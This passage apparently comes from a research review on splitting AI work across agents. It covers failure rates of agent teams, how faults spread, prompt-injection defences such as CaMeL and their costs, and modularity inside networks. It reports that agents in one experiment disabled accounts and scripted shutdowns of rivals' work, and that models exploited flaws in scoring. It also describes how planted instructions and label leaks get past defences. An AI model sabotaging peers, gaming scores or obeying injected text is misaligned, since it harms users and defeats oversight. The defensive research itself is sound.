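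Agents working alone failed to use something they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for centralized teams, in which a lead divides the work. This supports the claim that an agent with less to keep track of forgets less. Contradictions also fell, from 12–19% to 9%. Adding direct messages between agents to a team that already had a lead caused more confusion than benefit. These hybrid teams had coordination failures, such as misread messages or two agents taking the same job, in 12.4% of runs, compared with 1.8% for centralized teams.

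### Why teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, took a different approach and classified what went wrong in existing systems. They developed a list of 14 kinds of failure by reading 150 records closely, then applied it to 1,642 records from seven multi-agent systems. The failures fell into three categories:

| Category | Examples | Share of failures |
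|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Disobeying the task description, repeating steps, losing the history of the conversation | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent's input | 32.3% |
| Verification | Checking the result incompletely or wrongly | 23.5% |

An earlier version of the study, based on 210 records, gave 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, so the order of the categories doesn't depend on the sample.

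Only the second category clearly concerns the division of work. A single agent can also disobey its instructions, repeat itself or fail to check its answer. Cemri and colleagues didn't run single agents on the same tasks and classify their failures in the same way, so the percentages don't show how many of the failures a single agent would have avoided. They do suggest that reducing the messages between agents won't prevent most of the failures.

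The agents in those systems also saw more than they would in a narrow-context design. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), they shared a coordinator and workspace. When each agent has its own private context, some failures on the list, such as losing a shared conversation history, can't occur, but others become worse. A lead that doesn't ask for clarification does more damage when it can't look at the other agent's work, and a task's meaning is more likely to change as it passes between agents.

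Other failures happen only when a task is divided. A lead may never discover that another agent has the ability or information it needs, or may discover it only if the request happens to use the right words. An agent with narrow context doesn't know what it is missing, so it can't ask for it by name. For example, neither translator would think to ask about the pun in chapter 2.

### When agents have to agree

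Anthropic's August 2026 study includes experiments with both loosely and tightly linked tasks, which makes it useful for seeing where coordination breaks down.

The loosely linked task was to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs. In one arrangement, separate agents each searched an assigned part of the code. In the other, 45 agents each had their own machine, shared a forum, chose where to look, and reviewed one another's findings. With the model Mythos Preview, the separate agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. The 45 cooperating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, which is about three times as many flaws per token.

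However, about half of those 266 flaws were outside the directories that the separate agents had been told to search. Within those directories, both methods found about the same number per token, though only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. The cooperating agents therefore gained mainly by choosing better places to look, along with building tools and specialising in certain kinds of flaw. The agents with fixed, narrow assignments weren't worse at searching, but their assignments left out the places with the most flaws to find. Missing a flaw in one place also didn't affect the search elsewhere, so the effects of mistakes stayed small.

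Writing an open-world fantasy game for people to play in a web browser was a much more tightly linked task. Teams of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours, again with a forum and a shared store of code. Some teams had assigned roles and some had a "CEO" that gave out the work, but neither arrangement made much difference. All the games were bad. They didn't run at a speed suited to people, and players couldn't understand the controls.

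Coordination failed in different ways across the models. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code, and most never became part of the game, often because they conflicted with one another. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but they did so by having each agent keep to its own files and hardly work with the others. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on common files and got its changes accepted.

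The record of Opus 4.8 is close to Simon's picture, with busy groups of files and few links between them, but the game was still poor. Agents can avoid conflicts in the code by staying apart, but a game also needs one set of controls, one difficulty level and one story, and no tool reports a conflict when those don't match. The experiment shows that a low rate of conflicts is weak evidence that the pieces fit. It doesn't establish that isolation made the games bad, since Sonnet 5's were bad too and Anthropic says current models have poor taste in games.

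Anthropic's most direct measure of the harm from dividing information is a test borrowed from psychology. Four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four know favour the worse option. Each agent also has facts of its own, and together these show that the other option is better. The agents discuss the options and then vote.

A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups running other models in only 17% to 36%. Guessing would have been right half the time, so groups running most models did worse than chance. The agents based their choices on what they all already knew, and either kept the decisive facts to themselves or didn't press them.

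The test is deliberately extreme, because each agent's information matters only in combination with the rest. The facts would also have fitted easily into one context, so dividing them had no benefit. But a lead agent that receives four short reports can have a similar problem. Each subagent leaves out details that look unimportant in its own context, so the lead never sees the ones that would have mattered together.

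In another experiment, three agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and at first none knew about the others. Only one version could run in the end, so the tasks were fully interdependent. The agents took one another for saboteurs, disabled accounts, and wrote scripts that kept shutting down their rivals' work. In 98% of trials with Mythos 5, they eventually agreed on a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most trials ended with one agent locking out the others or with no settlement at all. The designer had given the agents separate instructions and machines, but their work still depended on the same program.

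Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding agents working together did worse than one alone in CooperBench, a test by Stanford researchers. Hao Zhu, the study's first author, called this "the curse of coordination".

### Longer context and stronger models

Builders divide work among agents partly because a model does worse when its context is long and cluttered. If models get better at handling a full context, this reason weakens. But models may also get better at coordinating, which would reduce the overhead of dividing work. The ten-piece example can include both effects.

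Suppose an agent makes a mistake in a piece 1% of the time when it sees only that piece, and 5% of the time when it has all ten in its context. Suppose also that a single agent never makes incompatible choices, because it can see them all, while separate agents have a 2% chance of conflict per link. The first row below gives the chance that the whole job succeeds. The other rows show what happens as the models improve:

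| | One agent | Ten agents, 9 links | Ten agents, 45 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 60% | 75% | 36% |
| Mistakes with a full context fall to 2% | 82% | 75% | 36% |
| Conflicts also fall to 0.5% per link | 82% | 86% | 72% |

At first, dividing the job is better if the job has few links and worse if it has many. After the first improvement, one agent is better in both cases. After the second, dividing the job is again better if it has few links. Whether progress in models favours one agent or several therefore depends on which of the two abilities improves faster.

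Kim and colleagues found some evidence that stronger models have less need of teams. The better a single agent did, the less it gained from extra agents, and this was their most reliable result. Leaving out a small term for duplicated work, their statistical model predicts that the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P$$

where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. This is zero at *P* = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, additional agents should do harm.

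The exact threshold is much less certain than the general trend. The first number in the formula could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second number were exactly right, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The threshold also has clear exceptions. OpenAI's models scored 46.5% alone on the financial tasks, just over the threshold, but 79% in centralized teams. On the command-line tasks, single agents scored well below the threshold, but centralized teams did even worse. A builder probably learns more from knowing that a task splits into separate inquiries than from the 45% rule.

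The threshold correctly predicted the effect of teams in 15 of 16 cases (94%) from the software and command-line tests, though each case used only 20 tasks. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes the threshold as a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. The full statistical model picked the best arrangement in 87% of the cases held back for testing but accounted for only 37% of the variation in success rates.

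The short tasks are a more serious limit. Trials averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens, a small fraction of what a single subagent may use in Anthropic's designs, though retrieved documents would have taken up more space. The agents had little need to protect their contexts, so the comparison measured the drawbacks of dividing the work without much of its main benefit. The models also date from 2025, and current ones handle far longer jobs. An equal-budget comparison on work that takes days would be much more informative about today's teams.

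There is less evidence on whether stronger models coordinate better. They mostly did in Anthropic's experiments, as suggested by Mythos 5's success in pooling facts and Sonnet 5's in sharing code. But *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a setting where they lost nothing by helping a teammate and were instructed to do so, and found that capability didn't predict cooperation. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result. Explicit rules for communication roughly doubled the performance of models that had trouble with the task, while small rewards for sharing helped those that could have cooperated but didn't. Designers can therefore reduce conflicts without waiting for better models by telling agents what to report and when.

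Saving time is a separate reason for dividing work. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that as tasks get longer, the benefits of working in parallel will become too large to ignore. Epoch expects that these agents will need to share context, stay out of one another's way and learn from one another. A company may accept a team that uses four times as many tokens as a single agent if the team finishes in a day what would take the single agent a month. Comparisons that hold computation equal don't measure the time saved.

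Speed also has limits when agents must talk to one another. In Kim and colleagues' data, the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, roughly as

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

For ten agents this predicts about 157 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. With a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. The limit varies with the model, since teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in web development, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of the work.

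The thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem far exceeded these limits, but they didn't all need to talk to each other, because the statement of each lemma fixed in advance what other agents had to agree on. A team writing a fantasy game has no such list of statements, so it has to discover what its members need to agree on while they work.

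## Keeping faults and attacks from spreading

The fifth premise in the case for modular AI is that having few links between parts keeps mistakes and planted instructions from spreading. Robustness in this sense depends on how far a fault spreads, not on how often faults occur. A boundary between two agents can stop one agent's mistake from becoming the other's, even though, unlike better training, it doesn't make either agent less likely to make mistakes.

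Confining failures can protect a team better than making them rarer, even when both reduce the average loss by the same amount. Suppose that on a typical day one agent in a team of 100 fails and causes nine others to fail, so the team loses ten agents a day. A model that fails a tenth as often reduces the average loss to one agent a day, and so does a boundary that confines each failure to the agent where it began. But with the better model, the team still loses ten agents at once about every ten days, which almost never happens with the boundary. A team that can do its job after losing two or three agents, but not ten, therefore needs the boundary.

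### When few links stop a fault

Suppose that an agent that goes wrong has a 20% chance of misleading each agent that reads its output. If three agents read it, it misleads 0.6 agents on average, those mislead another 0.36, and so on. If *R* is the average number of agents that each one misleads, the expected total, including the first, is

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

This gives 2.5 agents when *R* is 0.6. The formula holds only when *R* is below 1. If ten agents read each output, *R* is 2, and the fault can keep growing until it reaches most of the team.

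The same calculation applies to whole groups, which is why near-decomposability helps. If 100 agents are divided into ten groups of ten, the worst case is that a fault in any group always spreads to all ten members. If each group has only two links to other groups, and the fault has the same 20% chance of crossing each link, an affected group passes it to 0.4 other groups on average. The fault then reaches about 1.7 groups, or 17 agents, however densely the members of each group interact.

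A shared store of information undermines this calculation, because one false entry can reach every agent that consults it. *A Concurrent Modular Agent* (Maruyama, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) describes a humanoid robot with more than 20 modules that run independently, most of them using language models. A module that stops doesn't directly affect the others. But the modules also read from and write to a common memory, so one that keeps running and stores something false could mislead them all. The robot ran in public for 14 hours at the Venice Architecture Biennale, which is reasonable evidence that the modules can work together but little evidence of what a false memory would do.

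### Springtails and random networks

Ecologists have tested directly whether modules confine damage. *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact in experimental metapopulations* (Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with springtails, tiny soil animals, kept in networks of small connected habitats. The habitats formed modules, with more connections inside each module than between modules. The researchers disturbed the population in one habitat and measured the effect on the others. The modular structure protected habitats outside the disturbed module.

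They then used a mathematical model to test how general the result was. More modular networks had smaller total populations when there was no disturbance, but the protection from modularity outweighed this disadvantage once even a small local disturbance occurred. The experiment involved a single species, whose members do much the same thing in every habitat, unlike the agents in most teams.

Modularity has less predictable effects in networks of different species. In *Modularity and stability in ecological communities*, Grilli, Rogers and Allesina (2016) used random matrix theory to study whether a small disturbance to a community fades or grows. They found that modularity can stabilise or destabilise a network, depending on how the species interact. It stabilised networks only moderately, and only for particular parameter values. The opposite structure, with more interactions between groups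 than within them, could make a network much less stable.

### Links that carry corrections

Modularity can be destabilising because a link that spreads faults may also carry corrections. Suppose that *x* is the amount of error in one agent's plan and *y* is the strength of a reviewer's objections. The error grows by itself at a rate of 10% per day, and old objections fade at a rate of 100% per day. The number *c* measures how strongly the two agents affect each other:

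$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.1x - cy \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = cx - y$$

With no link, the error doubles every seven days. If *c* is 0.2, it eventually doubles every 11 days. If *c* is 0.5, it eventually halves about every three days. The error fades only if *c* is above about 0.32 (*c*² > 0.1). Weakening the link below that point makes the system more decomposable in Simon's sense but lets the error grow without limit.

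A designer therefore has to consider what each link carries. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, the teams whose agents never communicated amplified errors the most, probably because no agent checked another's work. Links also let one part take over from another, as when animals from a neighbouring habitat recolonise an empty one.

### Accidents without a broken part

Confinement depends on there being a faulty part to confine. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies system safety, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that many accidents happen without one. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999 even though its legs and software both worked as specified. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief false signals, as expected. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines too early.

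Isolating the software from the lander's legs would not have helped, because the software needed data from the legs to detect landing. Leveson treats safety as a control problem, in which a person or an automated controller must keep the whole system within safe limits. This requires accurate feedback about the system's state. If a team of agents restricts information to confine faults, its lead agent may not get this feedback.

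The sociologist Charles Perrow connected such accidents to two properties of systems in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In a system with interactive complexity, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another quickly, with little slack and few chances to pause or substitute something else. His examples include these:

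| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple, linear interactions** | Assembly-line manufacturing | Dams |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities | Nuclear power plants |

Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable, and in that sense normal, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a nuclear plant, small failures can combine faster than operators can understand them, whereas people in a university have time to notice an odd interaction and work around it. He also thought safety devices can add to the danger, since they are extra parts that interact with the rest of the system.

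Perrow's "tight coupling" is mainly about time and slack, not the size of one part's effect on another. An hour's delay before an agent's decision takes effect loosens the coupling in his sense, even if the decision has just as large an effect. Dividing an AI system into more modules can also make it more complex, because each new interface is another place for an unplanned interaction. A builder who follows Perrow would add pauses and ways to undo actions as well as boundaries.

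### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The most developed use of restricted information as a safeguard in AI is against prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in text that it was only supposed to read. A language model receives its instructions and its data in the same form, so it can confuse them. Training a model to resist planted instructions makes this rarer. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that instead limits what planted instructions can do when a model reads them.

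CaMeL builds on Willison's two-model design. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A user might, for example, ask an agent to find Bob's address in a message channel and tell him that a meeting starts at three.

1. A planning model sees the user's request and a list of available tools, but none of the messages. It writes a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the note.
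2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the messages.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the messages and returns the address. It has no access to tools.
4. The interpreter labels the address with where it came from and who may read it. Before it sends the note, it checks these labels against a security policy and either allows or blocks the action.

The guarantee covers which actions the agent can take, which the planning model fixes before the system reads the untrusted text. If the plan has several branches, the text can influence which one the interpreter follows, but it can't add a new one. The text can also supply a wrong address for an action already in the plan, which the policies are meant to stop.

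This guarantee holds even when a lot of information passes through the channel. The quarantined model may read a thousand pages and return ten of them, and the plan stays the same. CaMeL removes one effect of the text, its ability to create new actions, which is closer to weak coupling than to a limit on the amount of information.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 everyday tasks in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel systems. It completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a later test in which CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The developers of a rival system, which completed 59, ran this test on their own adaptation of the released version of CaMeL, so the result may understate what CaMeL can do.

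Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, separated the cost of CaMeL's two protections by running it with and without its policies on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They compared it with Randori, their own agent, which always enforces its policies. Each range covers the models they tried:

| System | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 67–71% |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% |
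| Randori | 65–75% |
| Randori, without endorsements | 54–63% |

The margins of error are large, about 19 to 27 percentage points, because there were only 16 tasks, each run three times. Still, turning on the policies roughly halved what CaMeL could do. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished.

The policies can interfere with legitimate tasks because some tasks depend on untrusted text. For example, an agent can't pay a bill without using the details on it. In Randori, the planning model can mark a specific piece of untrusted data in advance as acceptable for a specific use, which Garby and colleagues call an endorsement. An endorsement restores a link that the task needs, but it also restores some of the risk. Two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded, both on a task in which the user had asked it to follow payment instructions in a file.

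In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, an ordinary plan for the task would never contain the action the attacker wanted. Settling the plan before reading anything is generally enough to stop these attacks. Stopping the other third depends on the policies, which also cause most of the drawbacks.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks information. For example, it doesn't track the loop that retries after a plan fails. Each attempt reveals only one bit, whether a policy blocked the plan, but repeated attempts can reveal much more. A measure of a channel's width therefore has to include how often the system can use it. Randori runs on an interpreter with a computer-checked proof that information can't flow against the labels, except through explicit endorsements and through whether a run finishes.

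Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on the alternative. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) accept that such defences can reduce task completion by up to 30%, but argue that the usual comparison is unfair because agents in real use often have to ask a person before doing anything consequential. They counted how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could complete without asking. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that had to ask about every consequential action completed 24% this way. Fides, a defence similar to CaMeL, raised this to 50%, and Prudentia, a version that has access to the security policies when it plans, reached 59%.

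The method assumes that people always reject harmful actions, but people who receive constant requests may start approving them without reading. This strengthens the case for a defence that requires fewer approvals, although that defence protects only against attacks, not against the model's own misunderstandings.

### Why a zero can mislead

Systems can resist every attack in a test for very different reasons. For example, an agent may do so little that an attacker has few opportunities. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports that a filter limiting which tools an agent can use reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks from 4.3% to zero, but also reduced completed tasks from 87% to 25%.

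An attack success rate of zero can also simply mean that the model is hard to fool. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) attacked teams of agents in 949 test cases per model. With no added defence, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, while the success rate against the other models ranged from 1.5% to 36.1%. But nothing in the GPT-5.5 team's structure would have confined an attack that got through, and the researchers warn that stronger attacks might succeed.

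Peters-Gill and colleagues' main finding is that securing each agent separately doesn't secure the team. For example, a lead agent may receive a summary from one subagent and include it in its instructions to another. CaMeL treats the summary as untrusted while the lead agent handles it, but the second subagent receives it as part of a trusted request. Each agent follows its own rules correctly, as the parts of the Mars lander did, but the protection is lost when the summary passes between them. They prove that this can happen in any hierarchical team of two or more agents with an untrusted source, if users can ask for tasks in which one agent's results shape another's instructions.

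Multi-CaMeL gives each message between agents two separate channels. One carries instructions for the receiving agent's planning model to read, and the other carries data that never reaches that model. The interpreter blocks any instruction that includes a tool's output, and data keeps its labels when it passes between agents. Averaged over five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded against undefended teams, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL.

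On a separate test of 112 professional tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the two-channel rule lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Stronger models seem to handle these restrictions better, perhaps because a planner that can't see the data has to foresee more of what might happen.

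### Planning without seeing

Agents that operate a computer through its screen need this foresight most. They normally look at the screen after every click, but text on the screen may be untrusted. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL by having the planner write a complete plan with branches for whatever might appear, such as a request to accept cookies. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL's AgentDojo plans.

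This design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, and it improved some small open models by up to 19%. An attacker still can't add actions, but misleading content on the screen can influence which branch the agent takes. Policies are less useful here because a click has no fixed meaning. Foerster and colleagues therefore compare the screen with the page's underlying code or use a second model as a check. These checks reduce faults but don't guarantee that the agent will take the right branch.

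Some safety rules apply to a whole job rather than a single action. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that must approve any decision to cut a computer off from the network. CaMeL checks each action only when the agent is about to take it, so a long job may fail at its last step because nobody planned to get approval. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before the job starts. It translates the plan into a diagram of possible steps, searches for paths that break a rule, and returns any it finds to the planning model, which can try to repair the plan. The check can be thorough because one component has access to the entire plan.

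Agents with narrow context have little basis for recognising that a harmless-looking subtask is part of a harmful task. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) describes teams in which specialists start each request with a fresh context and normally never see the original task.

### Separate contexts for subquestions

Restricting information can also make it easier to trust what a model writes about its own reasoning. Many models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The steps are faithful if they reflect how the model reached the answer. But something in the question that the model never mentions, such as the user's opinion, may influence the answer.

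Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether dividing up the question would help. The model split each question into simpler subquestions. It answered each one in a separate context, without seeing the original question, and then combined the answers. For comparison, it also answered with an ordinary chain of thought, and with subquestions that it answered in a single context. The tests used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections:

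| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | Answers that change after someone adds a mistake to the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 21.3 points | 9.6% |
| Subquestions, one context | 85.6% | 29.1 points | 28.7% |
| Subquestions, separate contexts | 81.8% | 9.2 points | 33.6% |

The last column measures whether the model uses its written reasoning. If it does, a mistake in the reasoning should often change the answer. The two subquestion methods had similar results, so most of the improvement on this measure came from using subquestions at all. Resistance to suggestion improved only when the subquestions were answered in separate contexts. In a single context, subquestions did worse than an ordinary chain of thought.

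This is good evidence that a boundary can confine a misleading influence, because the two subquestion methods differ mainly in what the model can see. The boundary was incomplete, since the model could still see the suggestion when it divided the question and when it chose the final answer. It also lowered accuracy by about four points, partly because some subquestions didn't make sense without their context. In another test, where the correct answer to every worked example was "A", the three methods did about equally well. The experiment used only one model, related to Claude 1.3, which is now very old.

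Later work applied the same idea within a single model's reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes ways to make a model's answer depend on the question only through its written reasoning steps. These methods improved measures of faithfulness on arithmetic, code repair and mathematics problems. They also made it easier to see in the written steps when a model was exploiting a flaw in how its work was scored.

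Faithful reasoning can still be hard to check. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) presents one case in which a monitor with full information about the task failed to catch the problem, even though there was evidence that the reasoning affected the answer. In another case, the monitor succeeded although nobody had verified that the reasoning was faithful. A developer who uses separate contexts to make reasoning more faithful still has to test whether a monitor can detect problems in it.

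### Reviewers who see different material

*Artificial Organisations*, by Waites, describes a system that writes documents from source material and restricts what one of its reviewers can see. An agent called the Composer writes a draft, and the Corroborator compares it with the sources. If the draft passes, the Critic scores it from 0 to 100 without seeing the sources, and the draft usually needs 85 to be accepted. A reviewer who knows that evidence exists may overlook a gap in the written argument that a reviewer without the evidence might notice. The Critic has no software function for opening the sources, so the restriction doesn't depend on its following instructions.

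Waites reports that 69% of 474 writing tasks finished successfully. The Corroborator checked 733 documents and judged 381 (52%) to contain fabrication. Because the Corroborator had full access to the sources, this result supports checking drafts against evidence but not restricting what reviewers see.

The 52% figure may also overstate how often the Composer invented things. The Corroborator rejected six drafts in a row about the system's own features because the supplied documentation didn't support their claims, even though some of the features existed. So "fabricated" here means roughly "not supported by the documents provided". Waites takes the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents as a sign of genuine quality control, but a reviewer choosing at random would produce the same split. To measure the Corroborator's accuracy, people would have to check a sample of its verdicts.

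Scores rose by an average of 25 points between first and final drafts in the 98 projects with complete records. But the Critic gave these scores, and the Composer had revised its drafts in response to the Critic's comments, so the rise could reflect better documents or a closer fit to the Critic's preferences.

One case suggests how the two reviewers can complement each other. The Composer had to write a literature review from a search transcript that contained little more than titles, authors and snippets. The Corroborator rejected an invented set of themes, which a critic without sources might have accepted. The Composer then tried a plain list of the papers. A fact-checker alone might have accepted the list because it was accurate, but the Critic gave it only 28 because it wasn't a review. When the Composer refused to invent a synthesis and proposed four alternatives, the Critic scored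 that response 85.

Waites acknowledges that the study had no comparison group and used only Claude 4.5 models, which may share blind spots. The system also drafted the paper about itself, under Waites's direction, and had read about the theory its behaviour was supposed to illustrate. A direct test would be to give the Critic the sources in a random half of the tasks and have people grade the finished documents without knowing which half each came from.

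## Whether a trained network has weakly coupled parts

The sixth premise is that learned components are weakly coupled. A builder can inspect and restrict the messages between two running models, but nobody draws the boundaries between parts inside a single network. If weakly coupled regions formed anyway during training, a developer could delete dangerous knowledge, replace a faulty skill or check a model one region at a time. Researchers have learned a good deal about what the parts of networks do, but much less about how strongly those parts affect one another.

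### Parts, effects and inputs

Simon's matrix needs a list of parts and a number for each pair. In a network, the parts could be neurons, which each combine many inputs into one value, called an activation. They could also be attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, or whole layers. None of these is clearly the right choice, since a single computation may involve many neurons, several heads or more than one layer.

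Weights are an imperfect measure of how strongly two neurons are coupled. They determine how strongly one neuron's activation feeds into the next, but a large weight has no effect while the first neuron is inactive. Correlations between activations can also mislead, so researchers have to intervene, as they would with a team of agents. They often use ablation, which means switching a part off or replacing its output with a typical value.

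The result also depends on the inputs. Two parts may have no effect on each other when the network processes ordinary English but interfere when it processes computer code. To delete one of them safely, a developer needs the interaction to be small on every kind of input that matters. An average over all inputs can hide a rare but serious interaction.

### The shared state of a transformer

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Every layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, which contains the neurons. Each block reads the residual stream and adds its own result. Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that each neuron adds one fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation.

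What a block adds stays available to all later blocks unless one of them cancels it. A model with 32 layers has 64 blocks, so there are 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs in which the earlier block can directly affect the later one. If each block passed its output only to the next, there would be 63. The architecture therefore doesn't provide the nearly empty regions of a nearly decomposable matrix, so training would have to produce them.

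The residual stream is a wide channel, but training could still leave two particular blocks only weakly coupled through it, because a block doesn't have to respond to everything in the stream. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, point out that some of a network's parameters have no effect on the output for a given input, because the patterns they respond to are absent.

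One link between parts is hard to avoid because the model usually rescales the whole list to a standard size before a block reads the stream. Suppose the list is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and the model divides each number by that length. A block that uses only the first two numbers receives 0.6 and 0.8. If an unrelated part writes 12 in the third place, the length becomes 13, and the same block receives 0.23 and 0.31. Real lists have thousands of entries, so a single neuron's effect is normally much smaller, but anything one part adds will slightly rescale what all later parts receive.

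### Legible, rarely active and weakly coupled

People often confuse three properties when they discuss modular networks. A part is legible if a person can describe what activates it and what it does. Two parts are rarely active together if few inputs activate both, and they are weakly coupled if changing one has little effect on the other.

A light switch and a lamp are both easy to describe, but the switch determines whether the lamp is lit. Two fire sprinklers on the same water main rarely run at the same time, but when they do, each reduces the other's pressure. Two badly written programs on unconnected computers may be impossible to understand, but neither affects the other.

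Legible parts help someone monitor what a model is doing, and if few parts are active at once, an explanation of a single output can be short. But someone can remove or replace a part without rechecking the rest of the network only if the parts are weakly coupled.

### Clusters in the weights

Early attempts to find modules used only the weights. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated image-recognition networks as graphs in which each weight is a link between two neurons. They used an algorithm to divide each network into 12 clusters with as little weight as possible between them. They then shuffled the weights within each layer and repeated the process, to see whether the clustering depended on how training had arranged the weights or only on their sizes.

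Dividing their score by the number of clusters gives roughly the share of a cluster's weight that crosses its border:

| Network | As trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Small digit recogniser, pruned | 74% | 77% |
| The same, trained with dropout | 70% | 77% |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 65% | 68% |
| ResNet-50, another classifier | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3, another classifier | 24.2% | 24.5% |

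Pruning removes most of the weights, and dropout switches off random neurons during training. If the weights were spread evenly across a network divided into 12 equal clusters, about 92% of them would connect neurons in different clusters.

Training consistently made these networks more clustered than their shuffled versions. But most of the weight in the digit recognisers still crossed between clusters, compared with about 1% of the links in the building with well-insulated rooms. A much smaller share crossed in Inception-V3, but the same was true of its shuffled version, which suggests that its designers' layout probably accounts for nearly all of the clustering. An earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

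Filan and colleagues also tested whether clusters reflect the structure of the task. They put two digits side by side and trained networks to add them, which should reward processing each half separately. For comparison, they trained others on pairs showing the same digit, where the answer was that digit. After pruning, 71% of the weight crossed borders between clusters in the adding networks and 74% in the others. With pictures of clothing instead of digits, the order reversed, to 72% and 70%. The adding networks were more clustered relative to their shuffled versions in both cases, but overall the signal was small and inconsistent, even though the experimenters had built the division into the task.

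These measurements don't include activations, so they can't show how strongly the clusters affect one another on any real image. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) also warns that modularity in graph theory differs in important ways from modularity in engineering. A cluster of heavily connected neurons doesn't necessarily perform a function that anyone would want to replace.

### Functions that a network learns twice

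Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for parts by function. They trained a network on a task, froze its weights, and searched for the smallest set of weights that could still do one piece of the task. They then removed that set to test whether other pieces depended on it.

In one experiment, networks had to calculate two separate sums, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*. The researchers removed the weights needed for the first sum:

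| Network | Accuracy on first sum | Accuracy on second sum |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM, which works in successive steps | 2% | 100% |

Removing the weights for the second sum had nearly the reverse effect. This is good evidence of separable parts, because one function kept working after the researchers removed the other.

The parts were separate because the networks had learned addition twice. An engineer could safely delete one adder, but correcting an error in it would leave the same error in the other. The networks also had to learn the same operation from two sets of examples. These modules would be easy to remove but hard to improve, as in Hansen's objection that separating the genes for different traits leaves fewer genes to improve each one.

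Weight sharing depended more on where information entered and left the network than on the operation performed. When addition and multiplication used the same inputs and outputs, they shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle. The two operations were also harder to separate in the LSTM. With only the weights for one operation kept, the LSTM tended to produce invalid answers when tested on the other.

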